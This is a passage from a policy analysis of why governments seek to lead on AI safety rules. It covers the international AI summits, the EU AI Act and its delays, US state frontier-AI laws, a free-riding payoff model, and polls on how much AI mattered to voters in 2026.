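1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

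The first is mainly a goal for engineers, who do not yet have reliable methods for meeting it. The second and third would require companies to open themselves to outsiders, and a government would find these hardest to enforce without a law. Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester for nine years, so the name would link the prime minister personally to any agreement.

The compact drew a cautious response in the first week of December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs both the United States and China on board. At home, Barker reported on 2 December that Narayan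 had advised people to open a second bank account in case of further cyberattacks, which is not advice that ministers usually give to become popular.

### What later hosts did with the summits

Sunak's successors as hosts kept the format and changed the purpose.

| Summit | Host's main aim | What governments signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Recognition of extreme risks from frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers |
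| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU; a ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, and AI in the public interest | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories | United States, Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits for developing countries | Delhi Declaration: more than 80 countries | None among the leading AI powers |

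South Korea held its summit together with Britain and stayed closest to the original subject. The summit gave a middle-sized country with large chip and electronics firms a place beside the founders. Its most useful result was a set of promises from sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China. They promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The promises were voluntary, but they gave outsiders a more specific standard for judging each firm than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

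Emmanuel Macron, the French president, dropped "safety" from the title of the Paris meeting and called it the AI Action Summit. He wanted to show that France was a good place to build AI, and announced €109 billion of planned private investment on the eve of the meeting. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the other delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. RUSI, a British defence think tank, interpreted the meeting as a signal of commitment to accelerating AI in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and judged that the appetite for significant regulation had waned.

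The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, while China signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain had founded the summit series fifteen months earlier, and this was the series' third declaration. Refusing probably did Starmer no harm with voters, and it may have pleased the new Trump administration. Pleasing that administration mattered more to a government seeking investment than signing another declaration.

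Narendra Modi, the prime minister, opened India's AI Impact Summit before representatives of more than 100 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *PM Calls for Human-Centric AI at India Summit* (2026), and said that AI should remain accountable, sovereign and accessible. It was the first summit in the series to be held in a developing country, and Modi used it to speak for other developing countries. In The Statesman's *Priorities of Global South must be placed at centre of AI governance*, Modi asks for safety rules that anyone can inspect, a "glass box" rather than a black box. He also cites a standard thought experiment about loss of control, in which a machine told to make paper clips uses up all the world's resources.

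Safety was therefore still on the agenda in Delhi, but it had become one topic among many. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* records broad support for a declaration built on seven principles of responsible AI, with a strong emphasis on closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it. The United States signed this one, which suggests that the declaration demanded little.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Burnham has instead chosen to put the Manchester Compact to the G20, a smaller group that includes both leading AI powers and that Britain will chair. That choice is sensible, but it also shows that a first mover soon loses control of what it starts. Britain founded the summit series, but each host reshaped it around its own interests, and after four meetings Britain is looking for another venue.

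### China's rival offer

China has sought the same kind of standing. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Two months later he argued at the UN for new institutions and against protectionism (Edwards, 2025, *Li Qiang at the U.N*). The proposal is aimed largely at developing countries, which had little part in the Bletchley summit and want access to the technology at least as much as protection from it.

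China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so votes cannot explain their effort to lead on AI rules. That makes China the clearest example of a government seeking this role for influence. The case shows that influence is attractive even without an electoral reward, though it does not show that democratic leaders think the same way.

Competition between leaders also makes the influence they seek less valuable. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split technical standards and disrupt the supply chains behind AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), which the American think tank Brookings was using by July 2026 to prepare participants in an AI dialogue, describes the two countries as moving further apart. A leader who tries to mediate has more to do when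 the two sides are far apart, but is less likely to succeed. The American position also leaves little room for such efforts. On 1 September, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that, ahead of the G20's December summit in Miami, Washington would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI.

### How to tell whether a country gained standing

Leaders who say they have put their country in the lead rarely explain how anyone could check. Several measures exist, and they lead to different conclusions.

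Of the measures of a host's influence, signatures are the easiest to count and the least informative. The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to more than 80 in Delhi, while the signatories committed to less on safety. A host can always collect more signatures by weakening the draft or inviting more guests. A signature is evidence of the host's influence only when the signatory gives something up, as the companies did to a small extent in Seoul.

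Imitation is better evidence, because founding an institute takes money and staff. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up AI safety institutes in 2024, after Britain did. That November, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network of such bodies in San Francisco. Britain deserves much of the credit, but not all, because the American institute appeared in the same week as the British one and the US also encouraged some of the others. Imitation can also fade. The American body has changed its name twice and now receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In December 2025 the network's members removed "safety" from its name.

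The gap in budgets partly explains why Britain is still influential on AI safety. The AI Security Institute has around $80 million a year and more than a hundred technical experts, so it can do work that most governments cannot, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. A minister in a smaller state who wants to know whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid has few other public bodies to ask.

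Access to test unreleased models is probably the most valuable thing Britain has gained. Companies do not have to give a foreign government this access, and doing so takes time and exposes commercial secrets. They began to give it on some scale about a year after Bletchley, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The benefits go well beyond prestige. Because the British institute's staff had seen the systems at first hand, it could give the warning in November 2026 that prompted Burnham's statement to MPs.

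The access still depends on the companies' consent. Hits Radio reported in September 2026 that British officials had told AI firms they expected full visibility over new models and threatened to legislate if they did not get it. They would not need to make that threat if the government already had full access. MPs on the business and technology committee evidently had similar doubts, because they summoned Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss whether independent safety testing before release should be compulsory.

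Foreign public opinion is a fourth measure. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, which raises its score, and the answers probably reflect people's general opinion of each power more than knowledge of its AI policy. Still, the ranking does not support the idea that the country with the best AI companies automatically earns the most trust to regulate them.

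Pew did not ask about Britain, so the country that has worked hardest to lead on AI safety has no comparable score. Adding Britain to the survey would be cheap. The results would be more informative still if the survey were repeated before and after the Manchester summit, with countries like Canada or Japan included for comparison.

None of these measures shows how much influence Britain would have had without Bletchley. It already had Google DeepMind, strong universities and close intelligence ties with the United States, so it would have had some voice on AI anyway. Gill thought at the time that British influence might already have peaked, because the United States has most of the leading companies and China has greater economic weight. He thought Britain could realistically aim to stay useful, but not to dominate. Three years later, it has stayed useful. Its institute is one of the few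 in the world that both companies and governments take seriously, though its attempts to set rules for others have not yet produced any.

Britain could also use this position to help other middle powers cooperate on AI, as Chatham House, an international affairs think tank, recommends in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). The think tank argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate. Such a group could pool its testing staff and bargain jointly with companies even if the United States and China took no part. It would be much like the Norwegian and Finnish initiative that Burnham did not join.

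### Legacy and later careers

Some rewards go to the leader rather than the country. Gill thought the effort behind Bletchley suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy" and perhaps the other on his future.

Sunak's legacy on AI is better than the rest of his premiership might suggest, chiefly because of the institute. Few people outside the field now refer to the Bletchley Declaration, but the institute has staff, a budget and published work, which gives later governments a reason to keep it and to mention who founded it, as Burnham did. A leader who wants to be remembered has good reason to found something that successors will need, though the American institute's decline shows that they may still neglect it.

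Commentators were already suggesting in 2023 that Sunak might look for a job in Silicon Valley after losing office. They had in mind Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who became a senior executive at Meta. In October 2025 Sunak became a paid senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then vetted the jobs of former British ministers, warned in its published advice that people might see the appointments as giving the companies unfair access and influence within government. Its conditions barred Sunak from using privileged information, and from lobbying the British government for the companies until two years after he left office. Sunak told the committee that he would give the pay to a charity he had founded with his wife.

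These posts are weak evidence that leading on AI safety brings rewards. Former prime ministers receive such offers whatever they did in office, and Sunak also advises the bank Goldman Sachs. Clegg joined Meta without having hosted a summit. Sunak donates his pay, so money is an unlikely motive, but influence and interesting work are also rewards. The posts do show that leading on AI safety the way Sunak did does not prevent a leader from working in the industry later.

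Sunak never regulated the AI companies, and in a speech a week before Bletchley he said that Britain would not rush to regulate. A leader who hopes to work with these companies later has an incentive to lead in ways that burden the industry least, such as convening the companies, praising them and testing their products with their permission, and to avoid forcing anything on them. There is no evidence that this incentive influenced Sunak, who made the respectable argument that governments should understand the technology before writing laws about it.

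### Whether standing lasts without a law at home

Critics say Britain is asking other countries to accept rules it has not written for itself. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government that presents itself as a global leader while struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go and even which risks they should cover. Britain has had a testing institute for three years but has no general law on frontier AI. After the November cyberattack, the bill Burnham's government promoted most actively was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services and data centres but does not require anyone to make a model safer.

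The gap weakens Britain's position. Other governments can fairly ask why they should accept independent checks on developers, the third of Burnham's guardrails, when Britain has not made such checks compulsory. The institute's access also depends on companies' goodwill, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating, and Britain would then lose the expertise that makes others listen to it. Opposition parties can also go further than a prime minister who has only a proposal. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, called at his party conference in September for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI and for a new international safety agency.

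The government's reply is that expertise has to come before law. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared AI with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children working in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills, which was far too few but established that it would build the skill to act. In this comparison, the AI Security Institute corresponds to the inspectorate. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

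This view has some merit. Britain is a modest market for AI companies, so a British law would bind them less than an American one, and a badly drafted law could be outdated within a year. If other countries adopted Britain's testing methods, those methods might change more behaviour than a statute that applies only in Britain. Narayan is also right that many advanced models now circulate openly, which puts them beyond any one country's control.

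The history also supports the critics. An Act of Parliament allowed the inspectors of 1833 to enter mills without the owners' consent. The AI Security Institute has far more expertise than those inspectors had, but no comparable right of entry. A short bill could provide one without settling every other question about AI, and it would give Burnham something to show the G20 besides a proposal. It would also give AI companies a reason to oppose the prime minister, which summit invitations from British leaders have seldom done.

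## The view that moving first costs more than it earns

A government that waits can copy the parts of other governments' AI laws that work, while the government that goes first has to guess, and guesses about AI go out of date quickly. The European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators had to add a chapter on them, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

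The first law also provokes companies before it benefits voters. In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US law on "high-risk" AI systems. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that a trade group for more than 300 technology companies called the lawmaking "rushed" and warned that the law would discourage developers from doing business in the state. Companies can move investment, sue, or spend money against a politician at the next election.

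Within a month, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was using Colorado as a warning. Richards (2024), a policy director there, counted over 500 AI bills in state legislatures but found governors wary. Richards wrote that Governor Jared Polis's statement on signing the Colorado law sounded "more like a veto and a cautionary tale for other states". The Chamber represents businesses that would have to comply, so its warning was predictable. But a leader who wants strict AI rules may also prefer to see another government test them first.

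### Why politicians wait for each other

US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that one courageous state could act as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, asked whether politicians seeking reelection would run such experiments. Voters blame a politician whose new policy fails, but if it succeeds, politicians elsewhere can copy it without taking that risk and claim much the same credit. Each politician therefore does best to let someone else try first, and the country gets fewer new policies than its people would want.

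Leaders who copy the first mover benefit from a risk they did not share, which economists call free-riding. Bednar offers a related theory in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* that elected officials may choose policies by the risk to their own re-election instead of by the expected return. An AI law that would probably succeed can still be too risky for such an official.

An example with invented numbers shows the trap. The leaders of two governments, A and B, each decide whether to pass an AI law this year or wait. A working law is worth 3 points of political value to either leader. Writing one from scratch loses the leader 4 points through mistakes, industry opposition and lost investment. Copying the other government's tested law a year later loses only 1 point.

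If A moves first and B copies, A's leader gets 3 − 4 = −1 and B's leader gets 3 − 1 = 2. If both pass laws at once, both leaders lose the full 4 and get −1. If both wait, both get 0.

A's leader does better by waiting, whatever B does. Acting brings −1 either way, while waiting brings 2 if B acts and 0 if B waits. B's leader faces the same payoffs, so neither government passes a law. If only one had acted, the two leaders together would have been 1 point better off.

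Three changes to the example can make it worthwhile to go first:

| Situation | First mover | Copier | Each, if both wait | Each, if both act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| A disaster costs 2 to any leader without a law | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Being first brings a prize of 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying halves the first mover's cost | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

- **A visible harm.** After a disaster, waiting is worse than acting if nobody else has a law. But a leader who expects the other to act should still wait and copy. Only if the disaster costs more than 3 should both act at once.
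- **A prize for being first.** The prize might be attention from abroad or a better chance at higher office, and the leaders share it if they act together. Any prize above 1 makes moving alone better than having no law, but it has to exceed 3 before moving first beats copying.
- **A copied standard.** When B adopts A's law, companies face one set of rules in both places and have less reason to fight it or leave. A's costs fall from 4 to 2, so B's copying now helps A.

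In every row, the copier still does better than the first mover. A leader who wants to maximise political gain should therefore go first only when no one else is about to.

Adding more governments tends to strengthen free-riding, since each has more neighbours to learn from. Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) found an exception when several different policies are worth testing, because a government can then learn more by trying one of its own than by matching a neighbour. AI law fits this case fairly well, because one state can try independent audits while another tries legal liability.

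### The European Union's AI Act

The EU is the clearest example of a government that valued being first. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission advertises the Act as the "first-ever legal framework on AI" and says it positions Europe to play a leading role globally. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), the EU chose a type of law that binds companies directly, without requiring national parliaments to pass anything. The Act also covers foreign companies if the results of their systems affect people in the EU.

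The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applicants. Its chapter on general-purpose models deals most directly with frontier AI.

The EU had good reason to hope that others would follow. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". The EU's market is so large that many foreign companies would rather follow its rules everywhere than leave the market or make two versions of a product. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) explains how this can lead to new laws elsewhere. Guatemalan companies that sell in Europe have to meet the AI Act's requirements. They will probably lobby their own government to adopt the same standards, so that local competitors bear the same costs. If that happens widely, the EU is in the last row of the table, where copying by other countries reduces the disadvantage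 of having gone first.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), however, criticises inferring that companies endorse European values from the fact that they follow EU rules. A company may only be managing its legal risk, in which case the EU has gained influence over its behaviour but little goodwill.

It is doubtful so far that the effect extends to AI. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of EU law in the privacy policies of companies that offer chatbots. Terms from the GDPR, the EU's 2016 privacy law, were still common, but the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. The study calls this gap the "Brussels Mirage", a phrase taken from a legal commentary.

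This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a privacy policy is an unlikely place to mention an AI safety law and the duties for general-purpose models had begun only in August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for those models is a better test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. A developer usually sells the same model in many countries, so any extra testing it does for Europe also benefits users elsewhere.

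Governments have been slower to follow than companies. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, but Britain has not, and the US federal government has moved toward less regulation.

### Complaints, delays and the rules in force

Complaints about competitiveness began before most of the Act applied. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

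The delay also had a practical cause. Companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and nobody had written any. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard only in October 2026. A government that copies the Act later can use the standards Europe has spent years writing.

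Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In this view, the EU put off the problem without solving it, so the complaints are likely to return before the new deadlines.

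As of early December 2026, these obligations apply:

- **Since February 2025:** bans on eight practices, such as social scoring.
- **Since August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.
- **Since August 2026:** most of the Act's other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Regulators can now also fine developers of general-purpose models.
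- **Since 2 December 2026:** bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Older systems that generate content also have to mark it as artificial.

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending start in December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

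The EU therefore postponed its rules on everyday uses of AI but kept its duties for the most capable models. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, stresses that nothing already in force was rolled back and calls it misleading to say simply that the Act "was delayed". The Act's AI safety rules are largely intact, but it still did political damage, because the Commission spent much of the Act's second year explaining why companies needed relief from it.

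### Biden's order and Colorado's law

US President Joe Biden moved early by executive order, which doesn't need a vote in Congress but which the next president can also revoke without one. The order, signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, required companies training the most powerful models to notify the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to cancel it and did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

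The compute threshold in Biden's order survived in state laws. The order's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows. Biden's officials worked out that threshold, but few voters are likely to credit him for it.

The failure of Colorado's law was longer and more damaging. Its main sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, drew on a Connecticut bill that failed, reportedly after a veto threat from that state's governor, so Colorado took a risk that Connecticut had declined. Governor Polis signed the bill with a letter of reservations and told reporters that the start date of February 2026 left time for improvements. He also asked Congress for a federal law that would limit state rules, a request that the R Street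 Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* calls perhaps the most remarkable part of his statement.

Lawmakers first moved the law's start date to June 2026. Trump's executive order of December 2025 then singled out the law as "excessive State regulation", according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to overturn the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

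The 2024 law would have made companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year. The new law drops all of these duties and instead requires companies to tell people when automated systems influence important decisions about them, explain bad outcomes and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. In *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez conceded to CBS News that the first version was "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

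The original law never took effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* on 20 November that its replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. Even this weaker version has opponents. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least twelve months after the final rules are published before they must comply.

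*Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) instead describes this history as ordinary lawmaking. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the new law covers organisations of every size, whereas California's rules on automated decisions exempt many smaller ones. Still, Colorado spent two years on rules that nobody had to follow, while other states could watch without doing that work themselves. Its law mainly targeted discrimination, so it is only indirect evidence of how companies would fight rules about catastrophic risks.

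### California's second attempt

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and later signed another. SB 1047 would have required developers to give safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to switch off models they controlled. It could also have made them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Gluck (2024) mentions OpenAI among the bill's opponents in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

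In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and promised to work with the legislature on something better. He then asked a group of leading academics to recommend an approach.

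State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their report in drafting SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Newsom calling it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation". The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who reveal serious dangers. It does not require an off switch or make developers liable for whatever their models do.

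Newsom's main stated objection to the earlier bill was that it concentrated on the largest models, but SB 53 does too. This suggests that the lighter burden on companies did more to change his mind than the choice of which models to cover. Even with the lighter burden, some of the largest companies spent millions on a last effort to stop SB 53, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

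The second attempt benefited from the legislature's first, which had shown which provisions companies would fight hardest. Newsom learned this without having to enforce a law that might have failed. He could still claim to be first, because no other state had enacted a frontier AI law in the meantime. New York's legislature had passed one in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it.

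### Whether investment left

Companies often warn that AI rules will drive them away, and the figures from California do not settle whether they are right. When the governor's office announced SB 53, it said that California had 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and that San Francisco Bay Area firms had received more than half of global venture capital for AI and machine learning startups in 2024. Both figures predate the law, since the investment data covers 2024 and Newsom had already cited the 32 companies in his veto message that year. They show that California was in a strong enough position to take a risk, but not how companies reacted.

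Europe is not much easier to judge. It trailed the United States in AI well before the Act, so the Act cannot explain all of its present weakness. Britain had no such law, yet it attracted only about $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Macron announced €109 billion of investment before the Paris summit, six months after the Act entered into force. That is evidence against a general flight of capital, though leaders' announcements often include money that companies would have spent anyway.

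Moving offices would also do little to help a developer avoid the rules. The AI Act applies to companies that serve Europeans from abroad, and a frontier developer based in Texas will still want customers in California. To escape the rules, it would have to give up the market. A more realistic danger is that companies delay or withhold products. In 2024 Meta withheld an AI model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although that dispute mainly concerned privacy law.

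Colorado provides no evidence on whether these laws reduce investment, because lawmakers replaced its law before any company had to comply. A useful test would compare AI investment in California, New York and Illinois with investment in similar states over several years before and after their laws took effect. California's law has been in force only since January 2026. Until someone makes that comparison, there is better evidence of the fear of losing investment than of the loss itself. That fear can still stop a politician from acting, as Polis's reservations show.

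### What New York and Illinois copied

After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul proposed replacing it with text nearly identical to California's SB 53, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline for companies to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office to oversee the companies. They lost a provision that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, praised the alignment with California as a way to reduce conflicting rules.

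Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026. The law keeps the same basic design and adds annual independent audits of large developers. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. It passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. TechNet, a network of technology executives, worried that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without a national standard, but this complaint was narrow compared with the campaign against SB 1047.

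| State | Signed | Time to report a safety incident | Annual independent audits | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | 15 days | No | January 2026 |
| New York | December 2025 | 72 hours | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois | July 2026 | 72 hours | Yes | January 2028 |

The order of events supports Rose-Ackerman. Pritzker signed stricter rules than Newsom but met less resistance, because the template had become familiar. Resistance may also have fallen partly because AI had become more alarming by then. A sponsor in Illinois cited an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. But the reason OpenAI's representative gave had more to do with copying. Although the company still preferred a federal law, the representative told senators that aligned state laws could set a national direction.

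Free-riding does not fully explain what the followers did, because Hochul's legislators and Pritzker both added requirements that California lacked, as Strumpf's exception predicts. Those additions may yet spread. California also benefited from being copied, and a governor with national ambitions gains more from that than from most state laws. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers their laws a de facto national standard. Newsom called SB 53 a "blueprint" for places beyond California, in a statement quoted in *California Enacts Landmark AI Safety Law Setting National Precedent*, and within ten months two large states had used it as one.

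New York and Illinois copied California but still claimed the lead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* records that Hochul announced New York was "once again leading the nation" in a statement that also acknowledged California's framework. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) repeats a description of Illinois as a "national leader" in setting guardrails. A Chicago voter who hears only Pritzker's version has no particular reason to think California acted first.

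## How much AI matters to voters, and which part of it

A Chicago voter who believes that Pritzker led the nation on AI will not reward him for it unless AI affects that voter's choice. In the formula for votes, W is the share of people whose choice is affected by the issue, and estimates of W from the US midterms of November 2026 range from 1% to 56%. The view that voters reward leaders who regulate AI requires W to be well above 1%, while the other two views could hold even at 1%.

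The high figure comes from NBC's exit poll. It appears in the headline of *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), a post by the privacy group EPIC relaying another site's article. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, a majority told the pollsters that AI data centres were crucial or a major factor in their vote. The low figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, told a Newsweek panel a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

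CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (6 November 2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not independently confirm NBC's result. For the November 2025 elections, CBS News, NBC and four other news organisations shared a single exit poll run by the research company SSRS. If they did so again in 2026, both results come from the same interviews.

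### Why 56% and 1% can both be right

An Ohio voter might be angry about food prices, worry about health insurance, dislike Trump and not want a data centre near her home. If one pollster asked whether data centres were a major factor in her vote, she would say yes, but if another asked for the one thing that drove it, she would say prices. Without changing her mind, she would count toward the 56% in the first poll and not toward the 1% in the second.

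When a survey asks about each issue separately, people can call any number of them important. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on an October survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 85% named the economy among the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three issues. AI got about half as many mentions as health care.

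Polls that ask voters for the single most important issue don't show their second or third priorities. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, while a plurality chose the cost of living. Reason argues that the 3% understates voters' anger about data centres, because their main objection is the threat to their electricity bills, and a voter with that complaint may well answer "cost of living". The magazine adds that nobody would have named data centres in 2024.

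Poll results also depend on which problems are listed. In late August, Reuters/Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults to choose the most important problem facing the country from fourteen named problems, ranging from the economy (22%) to public health (1%), or "other" (7%). AI was not listed, so at most 7% could have chosen it as a separate problem. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI could have picked "economy, unemployment, and jobs" instead. The poll is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans were worried about AI, though the omission suggests that in August the pollsters did not expect many to put it first.

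Gallup has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, without giving them a list. People tend to answer with whatever is already on their minds, and the question doesn't prompt them to mention AI. But someone still has to sort the answers into categories. "A computer is going to take my job" could go under technology or unemployment, and how such answers are sorted can halve or double the size of a small category.

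Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, compared AI with many more issues than the other pollsters did. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that in the firm's research, which covered more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The ranking doesn't show how far apart the issues are, so the issue in 20th place could be barely ahead of AI or far ahead of it.

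| Survey (2026) | Subject | How people answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | AI data centres | Rated by itself | 56% crucial or major factor | EPIC, Reason |
| AP-NORC, October | AI | Could name several issues | 35% among the most important | EconoTimes |
| Gallup, October | Building data centres | Rated by itself | 30% extremely important | EconoTimes |
| NBC, October | AI data centres | One choice | 3% most important | Reason |
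| Cygnal, after the election | AI | One choice | 1% | Mills |

The figure falls as the question's wording gets stricter. "Extremely important" is a higher bar than "major factor", which probably explains much of the gap between Gallup and the exit poll. The rows also cover different subjects. The exit poll question was about data centres, so its 56% is not the share of Americans who voted on AI safety.

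Between 20 and 23 November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 US citizens which issue mattered most to them and why the Democrats had won control of Congress. Answers to the second question are weaker evidence of how much an issue matters to voters, because respondents were explaining other people's votes. Someone who had spent two weeks reading about a backlash against data centres might give that as the reason without having thought about data centres when voting. The poll also asked whether AI was advancing too quickly and whether the government should regulate it more. Cross-tabulating those answers with respondents' top issues would show how many supporters of regulation also put AI first, which is the figure a leader would find most useful.

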